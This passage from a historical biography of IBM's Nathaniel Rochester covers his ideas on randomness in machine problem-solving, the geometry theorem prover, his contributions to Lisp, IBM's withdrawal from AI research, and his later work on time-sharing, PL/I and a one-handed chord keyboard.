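This works if the person's culture has already supplied a good model. But when a scientific problem is unsolved, every reasonable action fails. Rochester attributed this to the rules being "slightly wrong", so the solution must look unreasonable to anyone who trusts them. The solver has to keep altering the model until it predicts correctly. A fairly new problem may need only a little randomness, but one that has long gone unsolved may need "a really bizarre deviation from traditional methods".

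Pure chance would rarely find such a solution, since only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are useful. Rochester imagined a program that executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, or about every 0.6 seconds on a 701 doing only additions. He expected chaos until the computer attempted a forbidden operation or happened to stop. He wanted a hunch instead, which is unexpected but guided by what the solver knows.

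The nearest practical method Rochester could find was an extension of the Monte Carlo method. When a problem has too many factors to analyse, a mathematician can have a computer run a few thousand random trials to get a rough answer. Rochester suggested using the results to decide which factors to neglect, so that the mathematician could solve the simplified problem by analysis.

He then took up the obvious objection that one could instead try every possibility in order, starting with the most likely. He gave three replies. Scientists working separately can use randomness to avoid repeating one another's work, whereas dividing the work systematically would need "impossibly detailed communication". Competitors benefit from being unpredictable, as game theory shows. And a machine probably needs randomness to overcome the "shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He conceded that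 he had not proved randomness necessary.

Rochester thought a machine capable of originality could be built either by copying the brain or by choosing a class of problems that require originality and writing a program to solve them. He expected that either approach would probably succeed eventually, but could not tell how many "years or generations" it would take. So far he had mostly studied the brain, because he already knew the state of computers and programming. He was struck that a faulty computer produces nonsense, while someone who is half asleep or slightly drunk tends to say things that almost make sense. He thought small errors in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way.

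He had run his neuron simulations partly to look for such a mechanism. By August 1955 he had decided that too many links between neurons and problem-solving were still unknown for this to work. He planned to finish the second set of experiments and then write a program for a limited class of problems.

He wrote nothing in the statement about the dangers of intelligent machines or how people might control them. The joint list of topics doesn't cover these questions either, and includes self-improvement only as a subject worth studying.

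### How good was the argument?

The case for randomness is strongest for a community of scientists. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible approaches and ten scientists each have time to try 100. If they all work down the same ranking, they try the same 100. If each chooses 100 at random, any one scientist misses a given approach with probability 0.9, and all ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Together they can expect to try about 650 different approaches without coordinating.

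A single computer has no colleagues whose work it might repeat, and when it tries to prove a theorem, it has no opponent who could exploit predictable choices. If its ranking of approaches is accurate and every trial takes the same time, working down the list finds the answer soonest on average. The argument for random choice in a machine therefore depends on the programmer's prejudices. If the ranking is badly wrong, random choice gives a neglected approach a chance of an early trial. But the programmer also decides what the program can vary, and a program that randomly changes only the numbers in a formula will never arrive at a different kind of formula.

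The larger gap is that Rochester had no method for making a hunch better than a random guess. He explained why it had to be better, and he hoped that the study of the brain would supply a method.

By late 2026 AI had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so machines can find original solutions, though this is no evidence that they do so through the guided randomness Rochester proposed.

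### The geometry program

The Dartmouth study took place in the summer of 1956. McCarthy remembered that most people came for short periods and did no real joint work. He recalled that only Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and IBM's Arthur Samuel had results from computer programs. His account omits Rochester's neuron simulations, which were nearly ready for publication. McCarthy was writing from memory and may not have counted them as artificial intelligence. In September, one journal issue carried Newell and Simon's paper on their logic program and the simulation paper by Rochester's group.

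That summer, Minsky suggested geometry because a figure could guide the logical reasoning. This gave Rochester the limited class of problems he was looking for, and he assigned the project to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who started work in September 1956.

Gelernter's program worked backwards from the theorem. To prove that two angles are equal, for example, it might look for ways to prove that they belong to congruent triangles. Each goal can lead to several others, so the number of possible paths grows quickly. If each goal leads to ten more, there are 10,000 paths after four stages.

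The program reduced this number by checking each new goal against a diagram in the form of coordinates. For example, a triangle might have corners A (0, 4), B (−3, 0) and C (3, 0), with M (0, 0) as the midpoint of BC. The program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, assuming only that AB equals AC. The goal of proving triangles ABM and ACM congruent passes the check, since both have sides of 3, 4 and 5. The program can drop a goal that requires AM to equal BM, because their lengths are 4 and 3.

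Dropping such a goal is safe because a statement that is false in a figure satisfying all the theorem's assumptions cannot follow from them. But a statement can also be true in one figure by accident. If A were at (0, 3), AM would equal BM, and the program might waste time trying to prove them equal. The program therefore still had to prove any goal that the diagram did not rule out.

Gelernter and Rochester explained the thinking behind the project in *Intelligent Behavior in Problem-Solving Machines* (1959), which IBM's journal had first published in 1958. They were interested in heuristics, rules that usually shorten a search but can fail, and cited Newell and Simon's work and Turing's 1950 essay on thinking machines. Their approach supplied some of the guidance that Rochester had been unable to specify in 1955, but this guidance came from the diagram rather than from randomness or the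 brain.

The program was proving theorems by 1959, and in 1987 McCarthy still considered it IBM's best work on artificial intelligence. Minsky had suggested the subject and Gelernter led the programming, so Rochester's contribution was to choose the project, back it and help work out its principles. The project also contributed to programming languages. McCarthy, as a consultant, proposed adding list processing to FORTRAN so that the program could handle chains of symbols. Gelernter's group did this and also made the operation that builds lists a function, which was the group's own idea and an essential one. McCarthy began work on the language Lisp in the fall of 1958, after concluding that FORTRAN was inadequate.

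### Printed letters, checkers and chess

Amdahl had meanwhile spent about a year on a program to read printed characters. It looked for "lakes" (enclosed areas, as in an O) and "bays" (inlets, as in a C), and counted how often lines crossed the character. He told Norberg that it recognized more than 95 per cent of characters in three standard typefaces and over 80 per cent of those from wire printers. IBM then moved character recognition to its Endicott laboratory, but Amdahl's group stayed behind.

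Samuel's checkers program was his own work, but Rochester helped protect it by convincing the laboratory's director that unusual programs, such as the checkers player and the neuron simulation, were a good test of a new computer. Samuel's program scored a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It compared this score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead, then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference, so it could improve with practice.

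Alex Bernstein and his IBM colleagues wrote a chess program for the 704 that was playing complete games by 1958. It picked seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four moves ahead, two by each side, so it reached at most 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a full search to the same depth would have reached 810,000.

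## IBM's retreat from AI, and Rochester's later work and honours

### A year at MIT

Rochester spent the 1958–59 academic year as a visiting professor at MIT, where he helped McCarthy develop Lisp, a programming language for handling symbols instead of numbers.

The summer before, he had invited McCarthy back to IBM. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) recalled choosing to write a program there to differentiate algebraic expressions as a sample problem. Differentiating gives a formula for how fast an expression changes. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its parts, so the natural program is recursive, meaning it calls itself on each part until it reaches a single symbol. The extended FORTRAN that Gelernter's group had built for the geometry program did not allow recursion. McCarthy wanted changes, but the IBM group seemed satisfied with what it had and, as he remembered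 it, argued that his additions were unnecessary. That fall he started a new language at MIT, where he and Minsky had just set up an AI project.

The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that Rochester "unquestionably" helped with Lisp, and the surviving memos support this. It also says that he "apparently" supported the founding of the AI project, but cites only his publications on AI as evidence. McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky asked the laboratory's director, who never required a written proposal.

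### What he added to Lisp

Lisp first ran on the IBM 704. Each word in that machine's memory had two 15-bit fields, each long enough to hold the address of any other word. To store the list (A B C), Lisp uses three words. One field of each word points to an item and the other points to the next word. The function *car* fetches the first item of a list, here A, and *cdr* fetches the rest, (B C). The second item is therefore car(cdr(list)).

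In *Symbol Manipulation Language* (1958), the project's fifth memo, Rochester took up McCarthy's sample problem by another route. McCarthy's program applied the known rules for sums and products. Rochester started from the definition of a derivative: increase *x* by a small amount Δ*x*, find the change in the expression, divide by Δ*x*, and let Δ*x* shrink to zero. For *x* · *x*, the change is

(*x* + Δ*x*) · (*x* + Δ*x*) − *x* · *x* = *x* · Δ*x* + Δ*x* · *x* + Δ*x* · Δ*x*.

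Dividing by Δ*x* leaves *x* + *x* + Δ*x*, which becomes 2*x*.

The program needed a rule for every step in simplifying such an expression, though a person does it almost without noticing. Multiplying out the brackets produces an *x* · *x*, which the program had to cancel against the −*x* · *x*. Other rules turned a product containing zero into zero, dropped factors of one, and removed double minus signs. Rochester wanted to study the manipulation of symbols, and he thought differentiation was a problem of about the right size.

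The computer scientist Stoyan, in *Early LISP History (1956-1959)*, calls the result the first symbolic simplification program. The group was still translating Lisp functions into machine instructions by hand, so the program may have existed only on paper at the time.

The memo also proposed shortening car(cdr(J)) to cadr(J), with one letter for each step, a shorthand Lisp programmers still use. Stoyan thought the proposal had lasting consequences but was not certain that Rochester invented the notation, since compound names of this kind do not appear in McCarthy's drafts until April 1959. Another of Rochester's rules was to start all the branches of a condition in the same column so readers could see which belonged together. He also wanted to bring back an operation for changing a stored list in place, which McCarthy had dropped in October. Stoyan traces two standard Lisp functions to that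 suggestion.

McCarthy credited Rochester with one feature of the language itself, the LABEL notation. Lisp borrowed from logic a way to write a function without naming it: λ((*n*), *n* · *n*) is the function that squares a number. This fails for a recursive function, which needs a name by which to call itself. LABEL supplies one. The factorial of *n*, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, becomes

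label(fact, λ((*n*), (*n* = 0 → 1, T → *n* · fact(*n* − 1)))).

The condition in the middle means "if *n* is 0, the answer is 1; otherwise multiply *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1". The function applied to 3 gives 3 · 2 · 1 · 1 = 6. Another member of the group, D. M. R. Park, pointed out that λ alone could do the same thing in a more complicated way, so LABEL was a convenience. McCarthy tentatively claims every idea in his history that he does not credit to someone else, so this credit is fairly reliable.

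Rochester and four colleagues were also writing Lisp programs to analyse electrical networks, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report he co-signed with McCarthy, Minsky and others. An engineer would describe a circuit using letters for the component values and get a formula back. Two resistors *R* and *S* in parallel, for example, act like a single resistor of *RS*/(*R* + *S*), which reduces to 2*R*/3 if *S* is twice *R*. The general formula for a larger network would be too long to read, but it often becomes short when the components are simple multiples of a few values. Rochester's group wanted to do calculations like these, where the result is short but the algebra leading to it may be too long to do by hand.

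### Why IBM stopped supporting AI

While Rochester was at MIT, or soon afterwards, IBM lost enthusiasm for AI. The fullest explanation comes from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, *AI: The Tumultuous Search for Artificial Intelligence*. *Scientific American* and *The New York Times* had run articles on IBM's programs for geometry, checkers and chess. Shareholders then pressed Thomas Watson Jr., the company's president, to explain why he was spending research money on "frivolous matters". The marketing staff had also noticed that the idea of "electronic brains" and "thinking machines" frightened customers. In Crevier's account, IBM ended its AI program and began telling the public that computers could do only what they were told.

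That message was true in the sense that a computer executes the instructions in its memory, but it left out what was interesting about the research. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could learn to choose moves that its instructions had not determined in advance. Rochester had spent years looking for ways to get a machine beyond the rules its programmer had thought of, and IBM was now assuring customers that this could not happen.

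The evidence for this story is thin. The sources mention only one document from the time, an internal report of about 1960 that, according to the National Research Council, "took a strong position against broad support for AI". The council does not quote the report or name its author, and it acknowledges having made little use of original records. It also says that work on checkers and chess continued, so IBM's withdrawal was less complete than Crevier's version implies. The claims about shareholders and frightened customers rest on Crevier's account, written more than thirty years later.

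McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that IBM became "intolerant of AI" in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983. He wrote this account without consulting documents or other people, and said that the subject needed a historian. In 1979 he recalled that IBM had "looked like a good bet" for vigorous AI research in 1956, but in 1987 he wrote that the company had never been interested and had merely tolerated it. Later disappointment may have coloured the second version. Still, he and the council date the change within about a year of each other, so the date is probably right.

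### Did AI hurt his career?

McCarthy also thought that Rochester's enthusiasm for AI "probably adversely affected his career in IBM after 1959". Rochester's job titles give little support to this. IBM made him director of experimental machine research in 1959, the year McCarthy thought the company had turned against AI, and named him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank, in 1967.

McCarthy may have meant something else. A Fellow has standing and freedom but does not necessarily run anything, and Rochester had once managed the engineering of IBM's main line of computers. Without IBM's personnel records, nobody can say whether he missed a promotion. His subject did change, since the biographies list work on circuits, programming languages and keyboards after 1959, but no further AI research at IBM.

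### New circuits

As a research director, Rochester oversaw work on two possible successors to transistor circuits. One was cryogenic circuits, which work a few degrees above absolute zero, where some metals lose all electrical resistance. A magnetic field brings the resistance back, so a current in one wire can switch off the current in another. A current in a closed loop keeps circulating without a power supply, and its direction can represent a bit.

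A tunnel diode is a semiconductor device that, over part of its operating range, carries less current as the voltage rises. With a suitable resistor and power supply, it can settle at either of two voltages, so one diode can store a bit. A flip-flop of the 1940s needed a pair of tubes to do this. The diode also switches extremely fast, but because it has only two terminals, designers struggled to keep its input separate from its output. Cryogenic circuits needed liquid helium. Transistors kept improving, and neither alternative replaced them in commercial computers.

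### Time-sharing and PL/I

Sources disagree about what Rochester did in the 1960s. The chronology that SNAC reproduces from the guide to his papers places him in the research division until 1965 and then has a gap until 1967. According to the 1981 biography reprinted by Modha, he joined IBM's Data Systems Division in 1961 to start a group that designed two time-sharing systems, QUIKTRAN and CPS, and made the first design of the programming language PL/I. The 1961 date fits the work better, because IBM's *QUIKTRAN Users Guide* (1965) shows that the system was already far along in the year when, by the other chronology, he was only leaving research. The biography also appeared in IBM's journal while he worked there, so he had a chance to correct it.

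Most programmers at the time handed in a deck of cards and came back hours later, perhaps to find that a misplaced comma had stopped the job. Time-sharing lets many people use one computer from terminals by giving each a short turn. If 20 people each get a tenth of a second, nobody waits more than about two seconds for the next turn.

QUIKTRAN let users program in a form of FORTRAN from a printer with a keyboard, connected to an IBM 7040 or 7044. In command mode the computer carried out each statement as soon as the user typed it, as a desk calculator would. In program mode it saved the statements as a program. QUIKTRAN reported errors at the terminal, and users could look for faults in their FORTRAN without studying the machine code. CPS, the Conversational Programming System, did a similar job on IBM's System/360 computers and offered a version of PL/I. The 1981 biography calls these IBM's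 first two time-sharing systems, though MIT had already demonstrated one on an IBM computer in 1961.

PL/I was an attempt to end a division between scientific and business computing that Rochester had helped to create. IBM had built the 701 for scientists and the 702 for offices, and their successors had acquired separate languages, chiefly FORTRAN for science and COBOL for business. IBM meant System/360 to serve both kinds of customer and wanted one language for it. In PL/I, the same program could store a sum of money as a decimal number with exactly two places and a measurement in floating point. Rochester should share credit for the language's "initial design" with the joint committee of IBM staff and members of the user group SHARE that worked it out from late 1963.

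### A keyboard for one hand

By the 1970s Rochester was at IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center in Massachusetts, where he and Frank Bequaert invented a keyboard for one hand. Their patent, *One-handed keyboard and its control means* (1977), describes ten keys for the fingers and four for the thumb. The typist presses several keys at once.

Ten keys are enough for the alphabet because a fingertip can press one key, two neighbouring keys or a square of four at once. Two rows of five keys give 10 single keys, 13 pairs and 4 squares, or 27 positions, which cover 26 letters and a space. Pressing N alone types "n", N and F together type "s", and the square of F, N, M and R types "v".

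Each finger can take a different position in the same stroke. Pressing T, H and E together types "the", because the circuits read the letters from left to right. The thumb keys can reverse the order, so that D, N and A type "and". They can also add a space, capitalize the first letter, or switch to numbers and punctuation. Chords that never occur in English could stand for whole words or phrases, and the inventors suggested "qz" for "Sincerely yours,".

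Bequaert and Rochester expected an average trained operator to reach at least 60 words a minute. To estimate a skilled operator's speed, they divided a sample of English into the longest possible chords and got 2.28 characters per stroke. At three strokes a second, the rate they assumed from stenotype machines, this makes about 6.8 characters a second, or 82 five-character words a minute. This figure was calculated rather than measured in a typing test, and it assumes that the typist can spot the best chord for each group of letters without slowing down, which may be the hardest part of the skill.

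Smith (2000), an IBM employee, recalled in *Chording Keyboards vs Dvorak or Querty* a working version of the patented keyboard for the company's 3270 display terminal, with separate models for the left and right hands. A number of them circulated inside IBM in the late 1970s, and he still had a left-handed one. He remembered three rows of five finger keys but wasn't sure, so the working version may have differed from the patent.

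In 1981 Rochester was developing a portable personal computer. IBM announced a Portable PC in 1984, but the biographies do not connect him with it. He moved in 1983 to the Entry Systems Division in Boca Raton, Florida, home of the IBM PC, and returned to Cambridge in 1985. He kept a supplementary fellowship there until about 1992, when he was 73.

### Government studies

Throughout these years Rochester also advised the government, often on problems close to his wartime radar work. In 1954–55 he was a member of Project Lamplight, MIT's study of continental air defense for the armed services. During his year as a visiting professor he joined MIT's Project Atlantis for the Navy. This was probably the antisubmarine work mentioned in his 1981 biography.

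In 1961 he took part in Project Beacon, which planned a national air traffic control system for the Federal Aviation Agency. An ordinary radar echo shows an aircraft's position but not its identity. Beacon's planners favoured transponders, which answer a radar signal with a code, and computers that could display each aircraft's identity and altitude on the controller's screen. The biography also mentions a panel on codebreaking, without naming the project. None of these accounts describes what Rochester contributed.

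### Honours

The Institute of Radio Engineers, which later became part of the IEEE, elected Rochester a Fellow in 1958. IBM gave him an Outstanding Invention Award for two patents, one on the 701's arithmetic unit and the other on the variable word size of the Tape Processing Machine, the prototype of the 702.

The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1984 "for the architecture of IBM 702 electronic data processing machines". The reference to the 702 is probably deliberate, since the society honoured Haddad for the 701 in the same year, but the rest of its profile of Rochester describes only his work on the 701. Neither the citation nor IBM's invention award mentions the assembler or artificial intelligence.
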